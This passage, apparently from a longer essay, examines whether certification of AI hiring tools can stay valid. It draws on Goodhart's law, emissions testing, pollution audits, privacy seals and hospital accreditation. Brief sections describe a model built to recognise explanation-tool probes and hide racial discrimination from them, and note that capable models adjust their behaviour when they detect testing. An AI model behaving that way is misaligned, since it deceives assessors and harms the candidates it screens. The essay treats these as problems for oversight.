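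Companies would respond by making safe predictions, such as "between 0% and 40%". The scheme can discourage this by applying its pass mark to the worst figure in the range, so that a vague prediction fails immediately. It also has to specify which quantities companies predict, or they will predict only what they are sure of. And it needs limits on the results as well as on the prediction errors, because a company could accurately predict that its process will overlook half the suitable women.

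Predictions also test only the hazards that somebody thought of. Finding the rest still requires random samples of unread files and a complaints channel that works. Even so, this approach gives an assessor something to verify and the people who write the analysis a reason to find out how recruiters really work.

### Questions for someone other than the certifier

Selbst and colleagues advise developers to consider the five traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate. They would have developers compare a proposed system with the existing human process and with policies that remove the need for it. For example, an employer with 2,000 applications for one job could stop accepting applications sooner, or require less experience and train people. A product certifier does not examine those alternatives, and the vendor that pays the certifier has no reason to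 request it.

A product certificate also cannot settle how much of a labour market one tool should control. Every hospital in a country might sensibly choose the same tool for hiring nurses because it is the most accurate, but one company's mistakes could then affect a nurse's whole career. Bommasani and colleagues want public agencies to monitor this kind of dependence and lawmakers to consider giving researchers access to vendors' data. An agency can compare outcomes across employers and vendors, which a certifier cannot do because it sees only the products that companies submit.

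## How can criteria stay valid once passing them pays?

The criteria suggested so far for the hiring tool, such as a limit on miss rates, would be most informative if vendors ignored them, but then the scheme would have no effect. Once employers refuse to buy uncertified tools, vendors will design their tools to pass, and a measure that used to correlate with good hiring may stop doing so.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it for control. A better-known later version says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is more about people's behavior. It says that the more an indicator matters to decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it,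 and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and considers some forms of it unavoidable.

### Why a measure stops working

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can fail once it is used as a target. Cheating is one of them, and a scheme that eliminated it would still have to deal with the rest.

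One way criteria lose validity is through selection on noise. Any imperfect measure mixes the quality a scheme is meant to certify with luck and irrelevant qualities, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. A second, independent test helps because a candidate who was lucky on the first is unlikely to be as lucky again.

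A measure that tracks its goal over the ordinary range may stop doing so at extreme values. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to the damage to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity of the problem depends on how measurement errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the problem is mild. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in the goal itself, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scores. A certifier should therefore check an extremely good result more carefully than an ordinary one.

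Rewarding a measure can also break its causal link to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of an AI model whose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers need more words. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, careful vendors may write longer test reports and also build better tools, but requiring long reports will mostly produce longer reports rather than better tools.

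The last mechanism is deliberate gaming. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions during the test. A developer could similarly program a hiring tool to detect an assessor's CVs if the assessor used the same ones every year.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a scheme certifies the top tenth of hiring tools by test score, and the goal is that few suitable people lose out. Measure both the score and the goal in standard deviations from the average tool, assume both follow normal distributions, and let the correlation between them be 0.6. The average score of the certified tools is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share of tools above it:

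average score of the top tenth = 0.1755 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.75

average result on the goal = correlation × average score = 0.6 × 1.75 ≈ 1.05

The certified tools are better than average, but by much less than their scores suggest. Even before anyone cheats, selecting tools by score favors those whose scores were raised by noise.

If vendors train their tools to the test and the correlation between score and goal falls to 0.2, the certified tools still average 1.75 on the score, but only 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 on the goal. Two-thirds of the benefit is lost, and the certificates don't show it.

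Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. If the scheme certified only the top 1% of tools, their average score would be about 2.67 and their average result on the goal about 0.53. Getting that result back to 1.05 would take an average score of 5.25, which means certifying only about one tool in five million.

The correlation falls because vendors prepare unequally. If preparation raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But vendors of weak tools have the most to gain from preparing, and if they also prepare the most, the score could soon reflect preparation more than quality.

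### Cars that do well in the laboratory

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more on the road than their official values, while cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more. We would expect the gap to widen like this if manufacturers were learning the test, but changes in how people drive could also widen it, and these figures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

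From 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic test. Fuel meters in about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023 put the new gap at 18% to 19% for cars that don't plug in. Drivers' reports on a German website put it at 11% to 12%. In both sources the gap is slowly growing again, so the better test delayed the problem but did not end it.

Plug-in hybrids are much worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the official calculation overestimates how much of their driving is electric. A vendor makes the same kind of mistake if it tests its hiring tool on the assumption that recruiters read 60 files when they read only ten.

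Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimate for the road by 1%. Because of this gap, buyers paid more for fuel than they expected, and governments that tax cars by official emissions lost revenue.

To check official ratings against real driving, the EU has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021, and national authorities must test cars already in use. These checks can lead to corrected certificates, according to the European Commission's *Cars and vans*. The EU plans to correct its calculation for plug-in hybrids in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the change, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The same article cites a campaign group's finding that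 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre, against an official 24. Companies that do well under an old criterion have good reason to defend it, even when the evidence against it is this clear.

### Who pays the auditor

A good test is also useless if the assessor makes up the results. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Polluting factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

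The system already had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit that cost up to 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

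Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but when independent engineers measured again, 59% of their readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings were false passes.

The researchers changed the rules for about half of the 473 factories in the experiment:

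- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the new rules, false passes became about 80% less likely. The same audit firms reported more honestly at factories under those rules than at factories under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

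The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so a certification scheme that counted only passes and fails would have missed most of the benefit.

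Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also think some parts would fail alone, since higher pay without random assignment, for example, would leave factories free to choose a lenient auditor. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

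AI certifiers should be somewhat cautious in copying this, because AI systems are harder to recheck. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later, but a second assessor of a hiring tool needs the same version, the same settings and new CVs. The incentives are very similar, though, when a vendor chooses and pays its certifier, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors before the experiment.

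### Measures of AI that vendors can tune

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that the two rose closely together on many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after simply training a bigger model. A criterion based on such a benchmark would become easier to pass with each new generation of models, even if no one had worked on safety.

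Vendors can also tune explanations. Software that explains a model's decisions often feeds the model altered copies of a real case and measures how the answers change. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but recognised the altered copies and gave harmless answers to those. Popular explanation tools then attributed the model's decisions to harmless factors. An assessor who relied on these explanations could have passed a racist model.

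More generally, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, the most capable models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.

Commercial pressure can ruin a measure even without these tricks. Their example is social media companies, which treated engagement as a sign that users were getting something valuable, when it tracked attention and revenue. Recruiters' satisfaction with a hiring tool could mislead in the same way, since a tool can please recruiters by sending them candidates who look like their last hire.

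### Rules for maintaining criteria

No single rule deals with every mechanism, and all of the useful ones cost something.

| Rule | What it mainly prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test cases secret and replace them regularly | Tuning a tool to known cases | Writing new cases and checking that they are equally hard |
| Inspect certified tools at random | A special version or setting for the assessment | Inspectors' time and disruption for honest vendors |
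| Collect outcomes from use | A good score that no longer goes with good results | Delay, privacy risks and work for employers |
| Pay assessors from a common fund and assign them at random | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Vendors cannot pick a specialist, and someone has to run the fund |
| Give certificates and criteria an expiry date | Reliance on outdated tests | Repeated assessments |
| Print the scope on the certificate | Buyers reading too much into a pass | A less attractive certificate |

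Only the test cases have to be secret. Vendors still need to know what the scheme measures and what counts as a pass. Replacing the cases also makes results harder to compare, because a tool that passed in spring might fail a slightly harder set in autumn. The certifier can run a few older tools on both sets and adjust for the difference in difficulty, as long as it has kept working copies of those tools.

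Random inspection can deter cheating with fairly few visits if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a vendor saves €100,000 by preparing a special version for the assessor, and inspectors visit one in five certified vendors a year and always detect the substitution. Cheating then loses money on average if getting caught costs the vendor more than €500,000, including lost business. If inspectors detect the substitution only half the time, the threshold rises to €1 million. A small scheme whose only penalty is withdrawing the certificate may have to inspect more often.

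Outcome data let a certifier check the criterion as well as the tool. Every few years, the certifier could compare tools' test scores with the results of work samples from real candidates. If the correlation across 30 tools had fallen to 0.2, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.5. That would be enough to conclude that an earlier correlation of 0.6 no longer held, so the scheme should replace the criterion.

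The comparison has to include tools that failed certification. Among the top tenth of tools, the correlation would be only about 0.3 even if it were still 0.6 across all tools, because their scores vary so little. A certifier that looked only at the tools it had certified could therefore discard a valid criterion. But vendors that failed have little reason to share their data, so the scheme would have to make sharing it a condition of applying.

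Outcome data can also become a target. If employers have to report how many unread applicants were suitable, some will choose lenient reviewers or easy vacancies. The certifier needs to draw the samples itself, which makes the data more expensive.

CDEI found a tension in cybersecurity between making certificates detailed enough to be useful and making them last, because more detailed certificates generally go out of date sooner. A certificate for the hiring tool's exact version might last only months, while one for the vendor's complaints procedure could reasonably last two years, so it seems sensible to give them different expiry dates.

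The scope could fit in two sentences, such as "In March 2027, version 4.2 missed no more than 25% of suitable women or men who applied for office jobs in Germany and France. The test assumed that recruiters read at least 60 files per vacancy." A hospital could quickly see that this certificate does not cover nurses. Many buyers will still look only at the logo, so the duty to state the scope has to apply to advertisements too.

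### Five requirements that pull in different directions

Papakonstantinou and colleagues set five requirements for certification: comparable results, assessment of systems in actual use, evidence of benefits as well as risks, independent governance, and a signal buyers can easily understand.

Two of these support the rules above fairly directly. Assessing systems in use requires outcome data and some form of inspection. Independent governance, in their account, includes openness about conflicts of interest and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Randomly assigning vendors to certifiers would make those checks much easier, because each certifier would assess a similar mix of vendors.

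Comparable results and a simple signal help buyers choose, but they also give vendors more reason to work on the score. If employers can rank hiring tools at a glance, a slightly better score is worth a lot of money. A simple signal also leaves less room to state what the certificate covers. Certification schemes should still make results clear to buyers, but a scheme that makes its certificate more valuable should spend more on keeping it valid.

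Companies that only have to meet a minimum tend to stop there, so Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose measuring benefits, with higher tiers for stronger evidence of good results and regular updates to the thresholds. Tiers could give the vendor of a decent hiring tool a reason to improve it. But measures of benefit are less mature than measures of harm, and engagement once looked like one. I would therefore require evidence of outcomes in actual use for the higher tiers, and would not accept scores from the vendor's own satisfaction survey.

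### Whom or what to certify first

The British government would start by certifying individual professionals. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also considers certifying assessment methods and accrediting the firms that assess AI, but leaves certification of AI products out of its scope. The department estimates that about 524 companies work in the British AI assurance market, but says the quality of their services is unclear. It also cites a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

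The roadmap favours certifying professionals in the near term because the alternatives depend on technical standards that are still being developed. Certifying a method of bias testing now could wrongly suggest that experts agree on it. Professional certification also involves more than an exam, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) lists codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices among the things that can make an occupation a profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* reports that a consortium is now developing professional standards.

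The Gujarat case suggests that certifying individual auditors will not be enough. The auditors there had the required degrees in engineering, chemistry or biology and had passed recertification. They knew how to measure pollution, but they did so far more honestly once their income stopped depending on the factories. Cihon and colleagues also gave certificates for individuals their lowest rating for advancing a scheme's goal.

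The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. This is better than checking qualifications alone, but an evaluator with no shares in a company and no managers in common with it may still want the company's next contract.

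The British plan has good reason to train assessors early, since random assignment works only if every assessor in the pool is competent. For hiring tools, a scheme could train a small pool of assessors, pay them from a common fund from the start, and certify tools for one narrow use, such as hiring for office jobs. Its operators would learn from those assessments which methods are worth making into standards. Waiting for mature standards before changing who pays seems unnecessary, since the conflict of interest exists whichever test the assessor uses.

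### Cost, small firms and predictability

All this is expensive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a 2021 survey on Common Criteria, the security standard, in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms gave up because of the cost. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI companies already produce much of the evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify it. That is convincing for a company with its own safety team, but a hiring software vendor with 15 employees probably has none of these records in usable form.

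Fixed costs hurt small vendors most. A €50,000 assessment takes 5% of a year's revenue from a vendor with sales of €1 million, and 0.05% from one with €100 million. If only large vendors can afford the certificate, employers will have fewer tools to choose from, and more employers will share the same mistakes. A common fund can reduce the problem by charging vendors in proportion to their sales, though large vendors would presumably object to subsidising their competitors. The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance on charging vendors, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves.

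Letting small vendors share test candidates, or beginning with a certificate for a single type of job, would be a fairer solution than giving small vendors easier criteria. A candidate wrongly rejected by a small company's tool loses the same chance as one wrongly rejected by a large company's tool.

The objection about predictability is harder to answer. A vendor may need a year to redesign its tool, and investors dislike rules that change during that work. CDEI found the same tension in several sectors, where certification has to withstand change yet stay open to improvement. Secret tests add to the problem, because a vendor that fails may not know why.

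School exams handle this problem reasonably well because pupils know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A certification scheme can likewise publish its goal, measures and thresholds while keeping its test cases secret. It can review what it publishes on fixed dates and give a year's notice of any change, except when closing a loophole that vendors are already exploiting, because notice would give other vendors time to use it. A vendor that fails should be able to see the cases its tool got wrong and dispute them, and the scheme can then retire those cases.

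## Do certified products and organisations do better than uncertified ones?

The people who run a scheme can follow every rule for maintaining its criteria and still not know whether certified tools treat candidates better than uncertified ones, because finding out requires comparing the two.

### How much a buyer can learn from a certificate

Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, of which 300 are good, meaning that few suitable people lose a chance at a job because of the tool's mistakes. Suppose also that 90% of the good tools and 30% of the rest meet the certification criteria. If every vendor applies, 270 good tools and 210 others get a certificate. An employer that picks one of these 480 tools at random has a 56% chance of getting a good one, compared with 30% if it picks from all 1,000.

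Of the 520 tools that fail, only 30 (about 6%) are good. In this example, an employer has more reason to avoid tools that failed than to trust tools that passed.

The general formula is:

share of certified tools that are good = b × g ÷ (b × g + (1 − b) × f)

b is the share of all tools that are good (the base rate), g is the share of good tools that pass, and f is the share of other tools that pass (the false-pass rate). In the table, g is always 90%.

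| Base rate | False-pass rate 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 30% | 89% | 79% | 56% | 39% |
| 60% | 96% | 93% | 82% | 69% |

The same criteria can therefore support a useful certificate in a mature market and a nearly worthless one in a new market where most tools are bad. A certifier can usually improve a certificate more by reducing false passes than by passing more good tools. Cutting the false-pass rate from 30% to 20% raises the share of certified tools that are good from 56% to 66%, whereas passing every good tool raises it only to 59%. However, stricter criteria will often fail more good tools too.

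All this assumes that every vendor applies. If only 20% of the good vendors apply, because their customers already trust them, while 80% of the others do, the certifier passes 54 good tools and 168 others. Then 24% of certified tools are good, compared with 32% of uncertified ones. An employer would do better to choose an uncertified tool, even though a good tool is still three times as likely as a bad one to meet the criteria.

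### A seal that marked the worse websites

This happened with privacy seals. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied TRUSTe, the best-known seller of such seals to websites. The data covered about half a million popular sites and came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

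Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for how popular the sites were and whether they were commercial. It also held among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. Edelman had some conflict of interest as a member of the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which offered its own way of judging sites.

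TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of Edelman's study by saying that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to change something first. Both this and Edelman's result could be true, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid spyware in its downloads. A site could improve its privacy policy, earn the seal and still send hundreds of emails a week, which is an example of means-ends decoupling. Enforcement also looks weak. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

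A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without that seal. This is weak evidence that stricter checks worked, because the difference is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were estimated to be untrustworthy more often. BBBOnLine also struggled with a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants.

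TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. None of its 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged all of them by their later behaviour, so the early figures are uncertain. He suggests that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites then benefited from its reputation because users were slow to notice the change. Something similar could happen with AI certificates, so a study of the first 20 vendors to join a scheme might make it look better than it will be five years later.

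### Better applicants, worse applicants or better conduct

Certified and uncertified tools can differ for three reasons. Certification may change what vendors do. It may also attract careful vendors, who expect to pass, or careless ones, who need protection from criticism. These last two are selection effects, and they can hide an effect of certification or be mistaken for one.

To separate them, researchers need to know how the vendors were doing before they applied. The table gives invented miss rates for two possible markets.

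| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1: vendors that get certified | 22% | 18% | −4 points |
| Market 1: vendors that never apply | 28% | 26% | −2 points |
| Market 2: vendors that get certified | 34% | 29% | −5 points |
| Market 2: vendors that never apply | 28% | 26% | −2 points |

In the first market, certified tools end up 8 points better than uncertified ones, but they were already 6 points better before certification, so only 2 points could be due to it. In the second market, certified tools are 3 points worse than uncertified ones, even though certification seems to have improved them by 3 points. An employer in the second market should be wary of certified tools, while a regulator should want to keep the scheme.

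Employers buying hiring tools do not need to know why certified ones are better. If good vendors apply for certification and bad ones don't, the certificate helps employers choose, even if it led no vendor to improve its product. For lawmakers who want fewer applicants wrongly rejected, it matters most whether certification makes vendors improve their tools, although better choices by employers also help.

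Some designs separate the causes much better than others.

| Design | What it can rule out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare certified and uncertified vendors once | Very little | Any earlier difference between them |
| Compare the same vendors before and after | Lasting differences between vendors | Improvements that happened everywhere |
| Compare the changes in both groups, as above | Lasting differences and shared trends | Vendors that apply just as they are improving anyway |
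| Compare vendors just above and just below the pass mark | Most differences between applicants | Small numbers, and vendors that can nudge their score over the line |
| Let chance decide who is certified or inspected first | Selection, apart from bad luck | Vendors that drop out or start preparing early |

Matching each certified company with a similar uncertified one is better than a simple comparison, but it accounts only for characteristics the researchers recorded. Those usually don't include how keen a company is to do the job well.

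### Factories with a management certificate

ISO 14001 certifies that an organisation has a system for managing its effect on the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it certifies the management system and does not limit the outcome, in this case pollution. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined 3,709 American plants subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 had the certificate by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each plant was breaking the rules.

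Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%. These averages are not quite consistent, because the paper also gives 11.4% for all the plants combined. After a statistical adjustment for which plants chose to join, the estimated benefit rose to 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash put at about 25 days a year.

The adjustment makes sense if the certificate attracted plants with problems, and to some extent it did. Plants that had broken the rules about half the time in the mid-1990s were nearly twice as likely to join as plants that had always complied or never complied. But the estimate implies that, without the certificate, certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time, 50% more often than the others. It also depends on the debatable assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it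 more likely to seek the certificate. Potoski and Prakash got similar results with other methods, so some benefit seems likely, but its size is doubtful. They also measured whether plants obeyed the rules, which a plant can do without reducing its emissions.

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used measured environmental results and calls the findings mixed and inconclusive. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference, and one found an improvement in one water pollutant but not another. The last, on 2,690 South Korean plants, found that certification made energy efficiency worse. (The list counts Potoski and Prakash's paper as a study of emissions.)

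Counting the studies for and against certification settles little because their quality varies so much. One favourable study reported that 75% of certified plants had reduced their toxic emissions, but it had no uncertified plants for comparison. Several of the studies that found no difference compared small groups without controlling for other differences between them. The largest study, which covered 7,899 American facilities, found no significant link between certification and performance.

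The 2025 study followed 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022 and controlled for each company's earlier performance. Companies that certified more of their sites used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and relied more on renewable energy. The carbon intensity of their non-renewable energy did not improve. This study is better evidence than a single comparison, but certification may not have caused these differences, because a company that decides to take the environment seriously might certify its sites and buy renewable electricity at the same time.

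Cihon and colleagues read the research on ISO 14001 more favourably. They cite studies in which the certificate correlates with good environmental practices, and those practices correlate with better environmental performance. It is tempting to join the two links, but the arithmetic doesn't allow it. If both correlations are 0.4, the correlation between the certificate and performance can be anything from −0.68 to 1:

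0.4 × 0.4 ± √((1 − 0.4²) × (1 − 0.4²)) = 0.16 ± 0.84

Someone therefore has to measure the link between certificate and performance directly.

There is some evidence that companies use certification to deflect scrutiny. Nemati (2019) points out that heavy polluters may seek it to reduce public pressure and inspections, which could make certified plants look worse than uncertified ones. *Strategic adoption of ISO14001 certification and stock price crash risk* (2025) found that certified companies' share prices were more prone to sudden falls, and interprets this as a sign that the companies had been hiding bad news. The pattern was especially strong where investor protection and audits were weak. This evidence is indirect, since share prices can crash for many reasons unrelated to pollution.

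The causes are even harder to separate in national statistics. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions*, published in April 2026 by Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports preliminary Canadian research on 83 countries. A 1% increase in certificates went with a 0.14% reduction in emissions per unit of GDP. EVS calls this stronger evidence than any before. But a country that moves from steel to electronics could gain certificates and reduce its emissions intensity without either causing the other. Promoting standards is also the job of both the Canadian and the Estonian organisations.

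### Quality management and injuries at work

ISO 9001 is a standard for quality management, as ISO 14001 is for environmental management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters of ISO 9001 with matched non-adopters among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Some of that difference is probably due to selection, because a company that expects to close soon has little reason to pay for a certificate. The evidence on injuries was weaker, and the total cost of injuries did not clearly fall.

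The more relevant certificate for injuries is OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001. Toffel and two other researchers studied it using American injury records in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries, and after certification their injuries fell further, by roughly a fifth. If that is right, the certificate helped outsiders recognise safer workplaces and made them safer still. Many of a safety standard's procedures deal directly with injuries, whereas the link between an AI management system and a wrongly rejected candidate is much less direct.

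### Accredited hospitals

Hospitals offer some of the best data because they record who dies. American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, must either pay a private organisation to accredit them or accept inspection by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using more than 4 million admissions. It adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, and for the hospitals' size, location and type.

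| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's strict thresholds. Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is a little too strong for the medical conditions, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. A true difference of 0.4 points would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which most patients would care about.

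Another limitation is that state inspectors visited the comparison hospitals, so the study's results concern what private accreditation adds to public inspection, not how inspected hospitals compare with uninspected ones. The two groups were also very different. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and 62% were rural, and statistical adjustment can remove only some of the effect of such differences.

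Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditors may have concentrated on hospitals' structures and procedures rather than on patients' results. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, an earlier study by Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), fits this explanation. Most of the team worked for The Joint Commission, the largest American accreditor. The study looked at 16 measures of whether hospitals gave recommended care, and accredited hospitals did marginally better on such measures, according to Lam and colleagues. An accreditor can apparently get hospitals to follow more of the recommended steps without saving many more lives.

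In a reply to Lam and colleagues published by the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and 4 were negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen were positive, 5 showed no benefit, and none was negative overall. These counts are more encouraging than one study with small differences, but they weight weak and strong studies equally, and researchers may be less likely to publish when they find nothing. Some of the favourable studies of mortality compared hospitals that met more of the standards with those that met fewer. A well-run hospital will probably do better at both meeting standards and keeping patients alive.

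Pellegrini argues that researchers should measure only the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to accreditors. A certification scheme for hiring tools, for example, should not be judged by its effect on unemployment. But if hospital accreditation is not designed to reduce deaths, patients should know that before they use it to choose a hospital.

A before-and-after study from South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found that deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell after hospitals gained accreditation. Staffing levels and patient characteristics had not changed significantly, but treatment for both conditions could have been improving in all hospitals, accredited or not.

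The Joint Commission inspects hospitals without warning, so whether a patient is admitted during an inspection week is close to random. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared mortality among patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in the week of an inspection with mortality among those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Both groups were treated at the same hospitals, so differences in which hospitals choose to be accredited cannot explain a difference in mortality.

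Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. In 1,000 simulations that assigned the inspections to random dates, 99.5% showed a smaller fall. Infections and other safety measures did not change significantly, so it is unclear what the staff did differently.

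The effect disappeared when the inspectors left. The Joint Commission visits every 18 to 36 months, so a hospital is under inspection for about one week in a hundred. A certification scheme for hiring tools might keep more of the benefit if it collected data from employers all year instead of sending an assessor every two years.

### What is known about AI

No published work on AI certification so far seems comparable to these studies. Neither the test of the emotion-recognition program nor the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials compared certified AI systems with uncertified ones. It is therefore unknown whether certified hiring tools reject fewer suitable people than uncertified ones.

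There is also little evidence from which to answer the question. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want more certification, reviewed existing instruments for governing AI and found none that combined basic governance requirements with independently verified evidence of good outcomes and a clear signal to the market. Their case for certification draws heavily on health care, sustainability and security, where certification has a mixed record.

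Aviation and medicine have compulsory systems for reporting accidents and side effects. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, and the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to replace one. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents, but most candidates whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will never know about the error and so can't report it.

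### A study that could be done

A new scheme will have too few assessors to examine every applicant at once, so it could run an experiment by choosing the order at random. If 60 vendors of hiring tools apply, the scheme could draw lots to assess 30 straight away and the other 30 a year later. All 60 wanted the certificate, so the two groups should differ only by chance. Just before the second group is assessed, researchers would compare how the two groups' tools treat candidates.

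The certifier would need a public register from the first day. It should list every application, including those that failed or that the vendor withdrew, and give the tool's version, the kind of job it covers and the dates. If it listed only current certificates, tools that lost theirs would disappear from the comparison, and the scheme would look better than it was.

Researchers should also publicly state their main outcome before the lottery, because a study that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if certification does nothing (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The miss rate in work samples from real candidates would suit this scheme's goal, as long as the certifier draws the samples.

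Sixty vendors is not many. Assume that miss rates vary between vendors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The smallest difference that such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting is then:

2.8 × 10 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 7.2 points

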